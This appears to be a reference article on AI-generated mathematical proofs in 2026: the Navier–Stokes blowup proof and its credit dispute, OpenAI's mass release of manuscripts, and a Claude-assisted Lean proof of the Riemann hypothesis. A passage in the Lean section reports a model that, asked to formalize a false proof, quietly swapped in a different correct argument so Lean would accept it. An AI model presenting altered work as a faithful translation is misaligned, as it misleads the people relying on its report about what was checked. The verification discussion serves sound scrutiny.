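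By 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had proved blowup for the Euler equations with a rough force. OpenAI's paper on those equations describes that force as having a first derivative but gives no bound on a second.

About a year before the OpenAI proof, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University took up this approach with Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who later worked on the elliptic curve records. They used Claude and Codex, and progress was slow until 15 August 2026, when they proved that solutions of the Euler equations with a smooth force can blow up. Lean confirmed the proof a week later. They also had an unconfirmed proof for a version of Navier–Stokes with weaker friction.

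Buckmaster called the first model-written proof "the most horrendous I have ever read", and the pair wanted time to rewrite it. They released their results late on 7 September instead, after word of their progress had reached OpenAI. Tao, writing before OpenAI's announcement, thought the pair's method was very likely to extend to Navier–Stokes.

Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof uses a method similar to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's. Fefferman told Quanta Magazine that those two were the heroes of the story. The proof fits the third grade of this reference's novelty scale because it settled a famous open question by completing a strategy that people had invented and published.

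### Buckmaster's complaint and OpenAI's reply

Buckmaster learned about OpenAI's proof in calls with the company on 6 September. Bubeck had told Alpöge that the model needed "very little human input", but Buckmaster says he found out during the calls that a whole team had been involved. The team had started after news of the pair's work reached OpenAI. Buckmaster was suspicious because almost nobody else seemed to be pursuing a smooth force, and he thought a model given only the problem statement would not choose that direction within days.

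OpenAI agrees that a rumour prompted the project. But it says the rumour was about Millennium problems in general, and that it learned only on 6 September that the pair had solved the Euler problem with a force. In TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, Bubeck says that nobody at the company saw the pair's work before its release. Bubeck adds that the team had no research-level knowledge of fluid dynamics and could not have contributed much to the mathematics.

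Both sides therefore agree on the timing, but no public evidence shows that the rumour revealed the pair's method. The agents could also have found it another way, since statements C and D allow a smooth force and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their papers. By OpenAI's own account, people chose an easier problem first, moved agents between problems and passed ideas between groups, so "very little" human input may be accurate for the mathematics but not for the management of the search.

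Private data is harder to rule out as a source of the ideas. Buckmaster and Alpöge had put their drafts into Codex throughout the project. Buckmaster asked whether the model had been trained on those sessions or had access to them. OpenAI answered that the model did not look up user data, and Buckmaster says it did not answer a second question about training. He says nobody has shown whether OpenAI used the drafts, and he does not claim that it did.

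OpenAI said in its published reply that it had accessed no specific user data to solve the problem. It could not rule out that data from the pair's use of its products, stripped of identifying details, had helped improve its models, but it considered this unlikely. OpenAI's Noam Brown added that nobody had looked at the pair's prompts and that the model had no live access to the web.

OpenAI may train on conversations from personal accounts unless the user opts out, but by default it does not train on enterprise customers' conversations, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). TNW says outsiders still need to know which products and plans the pair used, and whether OpenAI will release its agents' logs. Until they do, the drafts may have influenced the model, but this is unproven.

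As far as anyone has reported, the drafts contained no proof for the full Navier–Stokes equations, so they could not have supplied the whole result. OpenAI's agents had also solved the Euler problem without a force, which the pair had not done. But a draft could still have suggested a useful technique, and the Lean check does not show where an idea came from.

The two sides also disagree about authorship. Buckmaster says that Bubeck twice asked for Alpöge's removal as an author and, when Buckmaster threatened to go public, replied, "Why would you ruin your career?" Bubeck says the discussion was about a possible rewrite of OpenAI's own proof, with Buckmaster as lead author. Bubeck thinks an Anthropic employee should not be an author of OpenAI's work, but denies asking to remove Alpöge from the pair's own papers.

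Bubeck says he made the career remark in response to unfounded accusations, and has apologised for it, calling it an "extremely poor choice of words". Neither side disputes that he made the remark or that Alpöge's employer was an obstacle. No independent party has verified the rest of either account. OpenAI recognises the pair's priority on the Euler equations with a force.

Willison compares the rumour to news of a bug in computer security, where hearing that a bug exists can be enough for someone to set agents searching for it. The same may now be true of mathematics. A company that hears even a rumour with no details learns that a problem may be worth millions of dollars of computing.

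### Why the Lean proof does not certify the paper

OpenAI's written proof runs to 166 pages, and its Lean version reaches the same theorem by a partly different argument. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows how this can happen, using the school-level claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The researchers gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof based on the factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the original expression is 1. Asked to translate this proof into Lean, the model instead used the correct factorization, (x + 1)(x − 1)². Lean accepted the result because the theorem was true, even though the written proof was wrong.

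In the Navier–Stokes paper, they found a difference in a lemma about solving Nφ = F, where N is the derivative in the direction (√2 − 1, 1) and F is a periodic function on the plane with average zero. F is a sum of waves with integer frequencies k = (k₁, k₂), and one finds φ by dividing each wave by a constant multiple of (√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂. That number can be close to zero, but dividing by it enlarges a wave by at most a constant multiple of 1 + |k|.

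If F has four bounded derivatives, its waves shrink at least as fast as |k|⁻⁴. After the division they shrink like |k|⁻³, which is fast enough for the sum over all pairs of whole numbers to be finite. The paper therefore bounds φ using four derivatives of F. The Lean proof uses five, which gives a weaker lemma. F has derivatives of every order, so the weaker lemma can still be useful.

The paper and the Lean proof also differ in a step showing that two flows with the same starting point and force must be identical. The theorem needs this step because otherwise a different flow with the same force might stay smooth. The paper bounds the effect of pressure by the size of the difference between the two velocities. The Lean bound also depends on how quickly that difference varies from place to place, and its proof uses a different argument.

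Bastounis and colleagues attribute such changes to the way AI systems translate proofs. The model revises its Lean code until Lean accepts a proof of the theorem, and nothing tests whether the code still follows the paper. If the paper contains a mistake, the model can succeed only by finding another argument.

Lean has therefore confirmed a complete proof of the theorem, but some of its steps differ from the paper's. A false lemma in the paper would not make the theorem false. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim to have found such an error, and the differences they describe are fairly small. Specialists still need to review the paper, and people must also confirm that the theorem in Lean means the same as statements C and D.

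They also prove that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, a task they show to be harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. Because this result concerns all possible texts, it does not rule out comparing one paper with its Lean version, as they did.

The quality of the written proof matters because mathematicians want to learn more from it than whether the result is true. Tao calls solving problems like this one a "proxy goal" for developing understanding.

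### Blowup without an outside force

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge and Buckmaster, working with Matei Coiculescu, released a proof that solutions of the Euler equations can blow up without an outside force. OpenAI's agents had already proved this in September. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) describes the new proof as human-readable. The proof also has a Lean version.

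On the same day, Alpöge and Buckmaster released a proof, again with a Lean version, that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up without a force. OpenAI's September proof had left open whether friction always prevents a singularity when nothing pushes the fluid, and the new proof shows that it does not.

They used AI heavily, but their strategy was to find a flow that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, rather than to add layers of oscillations. If a flow satisfies the Navier–Stokes equations without a force, so does a copy with half the length, twice the speed and a quarter of the duration. Suppose a flow turns into such a copy after one second, then again after a quarter of a second, then after a sixteenth, and so on. It would go through infinitely many copies in 4/3 seconds, and its speed would double each time. Mathematicians call such a flow discretely self-similar.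 Alpöge and Buckmaster built an approximate one on a computer and then proved that an exact one exists close to it.

Tao calls this one of the expected paths to the result and says that the paper still needs a professional write-up. In the same post, he ranks the day's results by how well people had digested them, with the Euler proof first and the Navier–Stokes proof second, ahead of Alpöge's proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which existed only as Lean code.

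## OpenAI's mass release of proofs in October 2026

On 6 October 2026, four weeks after its Navier–Stokes proof, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts at once. An unreleased internal model produced the results, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The company had run thousands of agents on the Navier–Stokes problem. Most of the new results came from a single agent answering a single prompt, as Dent reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). OpenAI also disclosed roughly how many problems the model had attempted, so outsiders could estimate its success rate.

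### Counting the results

News reports gave different totals because they counted different things. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) counts 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release, leaving the 719 reported in Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026).

The 372 problems are groups of related results. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists one group that contains a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. The group also has separate papers that directly prove several of the conjecture's best-known consequences. The total had risen to 377 results by 26 October, according to *OpenAI Says Exponential Time Hypothesis Falls to 377 Math Results* (Hunt, 2026). OpenAI announced three further discoveries that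 day, which probably account for part of the increase.

The most detailed breakdown comes from Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, written four days after the release. The table combines their figures with Signal Desk's count of Lean proofs:

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Problems posed to the model | About 4,000 |
| Groups of results released | 372, or about 9% of the problems posed |
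| Groups that fully solve their problem | 63%, or about 234 |
| Groups that solve only special cases | 27%, or about 100 |
| Groups that rest on a counterexample | 21%, or 78 |
| Manuscripts whose main result has a Lean proof | 42%, or 300 of 719 |
| Papers withdrawn by 10 October | 3 |
| Papers repaired by 10 October | 14 |

The 9 per cent success rate includes partial solutions. The rate for full solutions alone is about 6 per cent. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a rate of 45 per cent. Any such rate depends heavily on the choice of problems. Henry Wilton, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), complained that OpenAI had not explained how it selected them.

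The 42 per cent is a share of the manuscripts, not of the 372 groups. The share of groups with a Lean proof could be higher or lower, because a group with three manuscripts may have a Lean proof for all of them or for none.

The average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most powerful subscription service. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate this at 1 to 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000, and conclude that OpenAI cannot have used swarms of 10,000 agents for the typical result. But the average covers only the results OpenAI released. If each of the 4,000 problems took three hours, the total would be 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours per group of results.

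Four-fifths of the groups do not rely on a counterexample. This matters for checking because a program can often test a counterexample directly, but it cannot test a proof about infinitely many cases that way. Some of the counterexamples also need long proofs. Fortnow lists a group of counterexamples to conjectures about infinite matroids, structures that no program could test element by element.

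OpenAI published prompts and short summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the proofs. For the rest, outsiders can read the finished argument but cannot see the prompt or how many approaches the model abandoned.

### When the checker comes last

In FunSearch and AlphaProof, the checker ran throughout the search, and its results determined what the system tried next. OpenAI's model wrote its October proofs in ordinary language, and Lean then checked part of the output. The company had followed the same order for ten results it announced around 1 August. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model found the arguments, people used the model to turn them into manuscripts, and the model then formalized each one in Lean.

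Working this way lets the model use any concept in the literature, including those missing from Mathlib, which in AlphaProof's time lacked much of olympiad geometry.

The drawback is that Lean no longer separates good attempts from bad ones. About nine in ten of the problems led to no published result, so the model or people at OpenAI must have judged which proofs were good enough to release. Such judgements can be unreliable. Most of the answers to the Erdős problems that Aletheia's own verifier approved were wrong.

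Three withdrawals among 722 manuscripts looks far better than that, but the count covers only the first few days of reading. Wilton expected mathematicians to need months to go through the proofs on the problems Wilton cared about, and found that the quality of the writing varied wildly.

All three withdrawals came from one wrong sign. According to Retraction Watch, it invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two other papers depended on. Other papers in the release also depend on one another. One concerns Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether an algorithm can decide if any given equation, such as y² = x³ − 2, has a solution. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole-number solutions, and the new paper deals with fractions. Its 62-page proof relies on two other results from the release, so an error in either would leave a gap.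 Nobody had confirmed either result by 10 October.

A Lean proof removes this risk if it includes every result it depends on, because the kernel then checks the whole argument. A false theorem can't have a Lean proof, so the other 58 per cent of the manuscripts probably contain more errors. But a missing Lean proof is only weak evidence against any particular paper, because a true theorem is harder to formalize if its concepts aren't already in Mathlib. OpenAI warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", and said it would add more Lean proofs as it obtained them.

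People also have to check that each formal statement matches the original problem. When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had yet confirmed that the statements matched. The work varies widely between results because some theorems need only a few lines of Lean and others need pages of new definitions.

### No zeros beyond 7/8

The best-known result in the release concerns the Riemann zeta function. For a number s larger than 1, this function is the sum

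ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend the Riemann zeta function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The points where the function equals zero, called its zeros, determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Apart from a well-understood set, all the zeros have a real part between 0 and 1, a region called the critical strip. The Riemann hypothesis is that these other zeros all have real part exactly ½.

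A zero with real part β adds an error of roughly x^β to the standard estimate for the number of primes below x, so the zeros with the largest real parts add the largest errors. In a 199-page paper, OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. The zeros are symmetric about ½, so none has a real part below 1/8 either, and a quarter of the strip contains no zeros.

The error is therefore at most about x^(7/8). For example, there are about 5 × 10^77 primes below 10^80. Ignoring smaller factors, the new theorem limits the error to around 10^70, while the Riemann hypothesis would limit it to around 10^40.

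Earlier theorems had excluded zeros only from a thin region along the edge of the strip. This region narrows as the imaginary part grows, so nobody could rule out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1. As a result, nobody could prove a bound of the form x^c for any fixed c below 1.

The proof also covers Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, .... It rules out Siegel zeros, hypothetical zeros of these functions extremely close to 1. Number theorists have had to allow for these zeros in many theorems.

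The main idea seems to combine existing methods. According to Leech and colleagues, the paper proves a new sieve, a tool for estimating how many numbers remain after removing those divisible by certain primes. The paper describes its contribution as making two known methods of comparison compatible.

The theorem has a Lean proof, and someone outside OpenAI has repeated the check. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's existing definition of the zeta function, so it is unlikely to differ from the intended theorem.

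This result is also an exception to the figures for the whole release. OpenAI says it did not come from the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours of computing. Four other papers in the release cite it, and at least one later paper builds on it. In November, a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, covered in a later section, superseded the 7/8 bound.

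### Matrix multiplication with exponent 9/4

Another group, number 107 in Fortnow's list, lowers the upper bound on the exponent of matrix multiplication from about 2.371 to 9/4, or 2.25. Strassen's algorithm gives about 2.807. The exponent can't be below 2, because the product of two n×n matrices has n² entries.

Each time the number of rows and columns doubles, the work grows by a factor of about 5.17 with an exponent of 2.371, about 4.76 with an exponent of 2.25, and 8 with the usual method. The new bound of 2.25 closes about a third of the gap between 2.371 and 2.

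In 1990 Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd published a bound of about 2.376 on this number, and researchers lowered it by less than 0.005 over the next 35 years. Nearly all of them refined the same approach, which starts from one identity and analyses larger and larger combinations of it. In 2015 Andris Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and François Le Gall proved that a wide class of such refinements could never give a bound below 2.3078. The new bound of 2.25 is lower, so its proof must use a method outside that class.

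Checking this bound is harder than checking AlphaEvolve's scheme with 48 multiplications. An upper bound on the exponent is a claim about arbitrarily large matrices, so it needs a general proof that either Lean or specialists can check. The bound also doesn't imply faster software, because it leaves out a constant factor, which was enormous in earlier record-setting methods.

### Local smoothing in every dimension

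On 26 October OpenAI announced three more discoveries. One was a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge posed in 1991. A wave can become extremely concentrated at one moment, but Sogge proposed that it cannot stay that way for long, so its average concentration over time should be much lower than its peak.

A collapsing sphere shows the effect. Suppose a pulse in three-dimensional space starts as a thin spherical shell with radius 1, thickness 0.001 and height 1, and moves inwards at speed 1. The following figures leave out constant factors:

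1. To measure concentration, cube the height of the wave and add up the result over all of space. At the start this gives about 0.001, the volume of the shell.
2. When the pulse reaches the centre, it fills a ball about 0.001 across, and its height has grown to about 1,000. The measure is now 1,000³ × 0.001³ = 1, a thousand times larger than at the start.
3. The peak lasts for only about a thousandth of the time that the collapse takes. Over the whole collapse, the average of the measure is about 0.007, only seven times the starting value.

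The conjecture says that every wave behaves in roughly this way, whatever its initial shape. As the pulse gets thinner, the worst moment can grow more extreme in proportion, but the average grows more slowly than any fixed power of that increase. Cubing is the right choice in three dimensions, and other dimensions use other powers.

Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved the conjecture in two dimensions in 2019, and OpenAI's model proved it in all dimensions on 18 October 2026. A Lean version was ready the next day. 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* that, according to OpenAI, the main idea is to construct a new auxiliary differential equation and use it to control the original wave.

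Mathematicians already knew that the conjecture would settle other famous questions. One is the Kakeya conjecture, which says that a set containing a line segment of length 1 in every direction must have the full dimension of the space around it, even though its volume can be zero. The two conjectures are connected because a rapidly oscillating wave can be broken into packets that travel along thin tubes in different directions. If tubes in every direction could fit into a very small region, the packets could stay concentrated for longer than local smoothing allows.

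Wang and Joshua Zahl's 2025 proof of the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions was one of that year's most celebrated results. According to 爱范儿's *王的猜想，被AI一夜通关* (2026), it became a special case of an AI result within about a year and a half. The new theorem also implies Stein's restriction conjecture, another central problem in the area.

*Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the manuscripts in this release as "a form of raw research data" and says that OpenAI asked outside experts to organise groups to study them. For local smoothing, the experts advised OpenAI to publish the proof at once. Another of the three results disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve. That proof also has a Lean version, and two of the three people who proposed the hypothesis agreed to help lead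 the study of the proof.

### The August complaint about missing credit

OpenAI's ten results from around 1 August had already started an argument about sources. An internal version of the model Astra found them, using about $2,000 worth of tokens in total. OpenAI announced that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Howlett reports in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that experts disputed this for two of the ten.

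One result concerns how tightly equal-sized balls can be packed in spaces of 1,000 dimensions or more. Steven Miller of Yeshiva University said that the proof depends on an argument from a 2016 paper that Miller co-wrote, and that OpenAI had presented the argument as its own. Miller accused the company of "running roughshod" over earlier work and said that this pointed to research misconduct.

The other is in group theory, which studies collections of operations, such as rotations, that can be combined and undone. Mathematicians had long wondered whether every group is sofic, meaning that simpler groups can approximate it in a certain way. The model found a group that is not sofic. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, was stunned at first but then found the result less novel than it had seemed. Its key step combined ideas from two papers that Andreas Thom had co-authored,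 one from 2016 and one from 2019.

The two complaints differ in seriousness. Miller says the paper itself uses a mathematical argument without proper credit. Fournier-Facio thinks OpenAI's mathematicians did their best to credit the earlier ideas in the paper, but objects that the publicity left them out. The two papers show that people had made progress on soficity in the past decade. OpenAI has since corrected the wording of its announcement.

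All ten results have Lean proofs, but Lean does not check citations, so specialists found the problem only when they read the papers. For the October release, OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study and set up procedures for correcting papers and citations. It also promised better citations in future releases.

### What experts thought of the ideas

Experts agreed much more about the importance of the October results than about their originality. Xiaolei Wu, a group theorist who also commented for Proofs and Prompts, wrote that the release had solved almost all the major open problems in the field. Wu had often tried one of them with ChatGPT and had expected AI to reach this point about a year later. Tim Santens had regarded the 7/8 theorem as "complete science fiction". Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said of one proof, "If a human did this,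 it would be an instant Fields Medal", one of the highest honours in mathematics (The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026)).

None of these remarks describes how a proof works, and neither does Frank Calegari's comment on the 7/8 theorem. In a digest that Leech and colleagues quote, he called the theorem "a very strong intermediate result" that nobody had imagined proving without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. A theorem can be astonishing even if its proof uses only familiar tools. On how much of the proof was original, Leech and colleagues quote another commentator's answer, "nothing much", but add a question mark.

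Roman Sauer called the model's solutions to problems 207 and 335 "deeply creative" and recognised one of his own techniques in them. The technique replaces a manifold, a curved space such as the surface of a sphere, with a related object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over time. Sauer had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert extended the work in a later paper. Both papers appear in the solutions to the two problems, which Sauer considers as unlike each other as two problems could be.

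The technique came from people, but its inventor was still surprised by where the model used it. Sauer's account is good evidence that the model can recognise when a method applies far outside its original setting. However, the account covers only two of the 372 groups, and someone whose work the model used may be especially likely to notice and admire that use.

Experts said similar things about the August results. Thom called the proof about sofic groups "creative and at the same time elementary". Howlett is less generous about it, crediting the model with superhuman patience in assembling pieces from the literature rather than a profound intellectual leap. *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (Yuen, 2026) discusses a result on a problem that Yuen had worked on for a couple of years as a graduate student. The proof starts from Yuen's own paper and goes beyond it with techniques that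 specialists probably knew.

These experts largely agree that the model took many of its ingredients from published work. They disagree about how much credit a new combination deserves, as mathematicians do with human proofs. On this reference's novelty scale, most of the full solutions probably belong in the third grade, open questions settled by existing methods. The 9/4 bound belongs in the second grade because it improves the value of a known quantity, but it could move to the fourth if others use whatever idea took it past the 2.3078 barrier. The auxiliary equation behind local smoothing may also belong in the fourth grade, but analysts first need time to try it on other problems.

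## The Riemann hypothesis: a proof checked before it was understood

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician behind the elliptic curves of rank 30 and 31, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, although nobody could yet explain the argument from start to finish.

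### What the hypothesis says

In October, OpenAI's model had shown that no zero of the zeta function has a real part above 7/8. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that, apart from a well-understood set, all the zeros have real part exactly ½. The zeros carry information about prime numbers because the function's sum over all whole numbers equals a product with one factor for each prime:

ζ(s) = 1/(1 − 2^−s) × 1/(1 − 3^−s) × 1/(1 − 5^−s) × …

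The factor for 2 accounts for 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the factor for 3 accounts for 1, 3, 9 and so on. As Dunn (2026) explains in *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn*, multiplying all the factors gives every whole number exactly once, because each number has only one factorization into primes.

In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) states the hypothesis without the zeta function. Suppose each whole number x above 1 had a 1/ln x chance of being prime, independently of the others. The hypothesis is that the actual number of primes up to n differs from the number expected from these chances by no more than about √n, ignoring logarithmic factors. For n = 1,000,000, the expected number is about 78,628 and the actual number is 78,498, a difference of 130. The hypothesis allows a difference of up to √n · ln n/(8π), or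 about 550.

No amount of counting could have settled the question. plusbeauxjours' *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?* gives a cautionary example. The standard estimate of the number of primes is too high everywhere up to 10^19, but mathematicians have proved that it becomes too low somewhere near 1.4 × 10^316.

Thousands of published results assume the hypothesis, and few people expected a proof soon. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had tried and failed to solve the problem, though it improved a related result. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* called the hypothesis "no closer to being solved." A week before the release, forecasters on the website Metaculus still expected a proof around 2035.

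Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that this case differs from earlier ones because people had named the problem in advance as a warning sign. A sceptic could say that the earlier famous problems just happened to be easy for AI. Yudkowsky's point is fair, though some selection remains, since OpenAI's agents had tried all the open Millennium problems in September and solved only one.

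### The release

The archive has 175,187 files, with about 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments (Maier 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). It probably contains more Lean code than people have ever written by hand (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). AI had recently become much faster at producing formal proofs. Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days in September, and by 9 November the company could do the same work in 30 hours (Quanta Magazine, *Transformation*).

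In a four-page note, Alpöge said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages and was too unreadable to post. Three days later he admitted that this number was a joke. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the real length was about 60,000 pages. In the Navier–Stokes case, the Lean code had differed from the written proof. That could not happen here because no written proof was posted.

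### Who did what

Alpöge had worked with Claude for months on a wide range of mathematics, but the note's timeline for this proof covers only six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November. It begins with a result from OpenAI's October release. Alpöge describes combining two ideas from a simplified setting and guiding the work to the corresponding situation in the real problem. From there Claude supplied most of the technical argument and, in Alpöge's words, "far outpaced me near the finish line". Alpöge has not yet mastered large parts of the result.

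Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, emphasizes the human contribution and doubts that current AI could have found the proof alone. Claude's failed attempt in August is only weak evidence for this view because it came before the October result that started the timeline. Nobody has reported testing the same model with the same starting material but without Alpöge.

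The process also differed from OpenAI's October release, where most results came from a single prompt. An outsider cannot precisely separate the two contributions from the note, because it is one participant's recollection and Claude compiled the timeline.

### Is the formal statement the right one?

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard had published *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on the blog Xena, with four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof. The first is whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intend.

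Buzzard's example of a failure is a version of Fermat's Last Theorem stating that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. This is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include 0, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will accept the statement as a definition, but nobody could prove it. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. For example, if someone defined the zeta function so that it was never zero, the Riemann hypothesis would have a one-line proof.

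Sometimes the code proves a different theorem. Buzzard found that in about 38 of the 290 OpenAI papers with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main result. That would leave about 252 with a formal proof of the main result, or 35 per cent of the manuscripts, fewer than earlier counts suggested.

For the Riemann hypothesis, Mathlib already contained a statement that Loeffler and Stoll had described in 2025, so nobody could have tailored it to this proof. Slightly rearranged, it reads:

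```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 →
    (¬ ∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) →
    s ≠ 1 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of s is ½. The zeros at the negative even numbers are well understood. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so the statement excludes that point.

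Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted this definition. Other theorems are much harder to check this way. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom Math recently formalized, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all.

### Does the code compile?

A proof fails this second test if Lean reports an error while compiling it or if the code works only with an altered copy of Mathlib. A proof with a missing step also fails, even though Lean compiles the file with a warning if the user writes `sorry` in place of that step.

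Running the test is itself difficult for very large proofs. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory while checking Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and he declined to vouch for the proof until the company provided access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof within a day and obtained the same exported proof file, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Maier reports that the archive's Mathlib files matched the official ones byte for byte and that a text search found no `sorry`.

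### Does it prove that statement?

A library can compile without proving the Riemann hypothesis. Its final theorem might use the name `RiemannHypothesis` for an easier claim, or rely on an added axiom that assumes the conclusion.

To rule this out, Lean users wrote a separate file that contains the hypothesis and imports only Mathlib, so nothing in Alpöge's 17 million lines could change its meaning. Two independent tools, comparator and a comparison mode in a new proof checker called con-leche, then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly the statement in that file.

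The number theorist Michael Rubinstein checked the proof's axioms and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that it depends only on Lean's three standard ones.

### Does it exploit a flaw in Lean?

A bug in the kernel could cause it to accept a false proof, and this had happened four months earlier. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1.

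In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains that the kernel had failed to check part of a certain kind of nested definition. The independent checker nanoda did not have this bug, but a week-old version of it accepted the proof because of a different bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving a report of the kernel bug.

The case showed that a second checker helps only if it is up to date, and it increased interest in checkers that come with a proof of their own correctness, such as con-leche. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), anything con-leche accepts has a consistent interpretation in set theory, provided set theory itself is consistent. A bug in the compiler could still make con-leche give a wrong answer, so Lean also includes con-ron, a version in another programming language.

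The Riemann proof would have failed this fourth test if any sound, current checker had rejected a step, but none did. Lean's kernel, nanoda, con-leche, con-ron and other checkers all accepted it. They worked from an exported file of plain proof data, so malicious code in the source could not affect them.

These checkers are not completely independent. Claude wrote con-leche and its correctness proof under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, and Lean's official kernel checked that proof. Models from one company therefore helped write both the Riemann proof and one of its checkers. This would be a serious concern if con-leche were the only checker, but nanoda was developed separately. Breitner also reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless someone had asked it to.

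Some of the slowest runs had not finished when the communities published their certificate on 21 November. Maier notes that comparator had confirmed the statement by the next morning but was still running the kernel on the full proof, and that Buzzard was waiting for the result. A much shorter version of the proof soon made a complete run easier.

### The 76,000-line version

On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems. It has about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. Rubinstein ran comparator in its strictest mode on the new proof, and after five hours all six kernels had accepted it. Rubinstein's computing cluster did not allow comparator to be isolated from the rest of the machine, as it usually is, but Andrew Sutherland of MIT got the same result with the isolation in place.

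Both versions prove the Riemann hypothesis and four other theorems, which state the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. Primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, … therefore also follow their expected frequency as closely as the hypothesis predicts. Mathematicians often use "generalized Riemann hypothesis" for a claim about much broader families of functions, which the proof does not cover.

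### What people know about the strategy

An illustrated guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into three steps:

1. Take a weighted sum over the primes up to x and subtract its expected value. The proof shows that suitable combinations of such sums stay below roughly x^½ throughout certain long ranges, from Y to Y^(3/2), with Y as large as one likes.
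2. Suppose there were a zero with a real part β greater than ½. It would add a wave to the sum whose height grows like x^β. The wave would eventually rise above the limit from step 1, so there is no such zero.
3. By symmetry, no zero has a real part below ½ either.

For example, a zero with real part 0.6 would add a wave of height about 10^24 at x = 10^40, ignoring constant factors, while the limit there is close to 10^20. An upper limit on the sum is enough, because a wave that goes down also comes back up. The combinations in step 1 use positive weights so that the waves from different sums cannot cancel.

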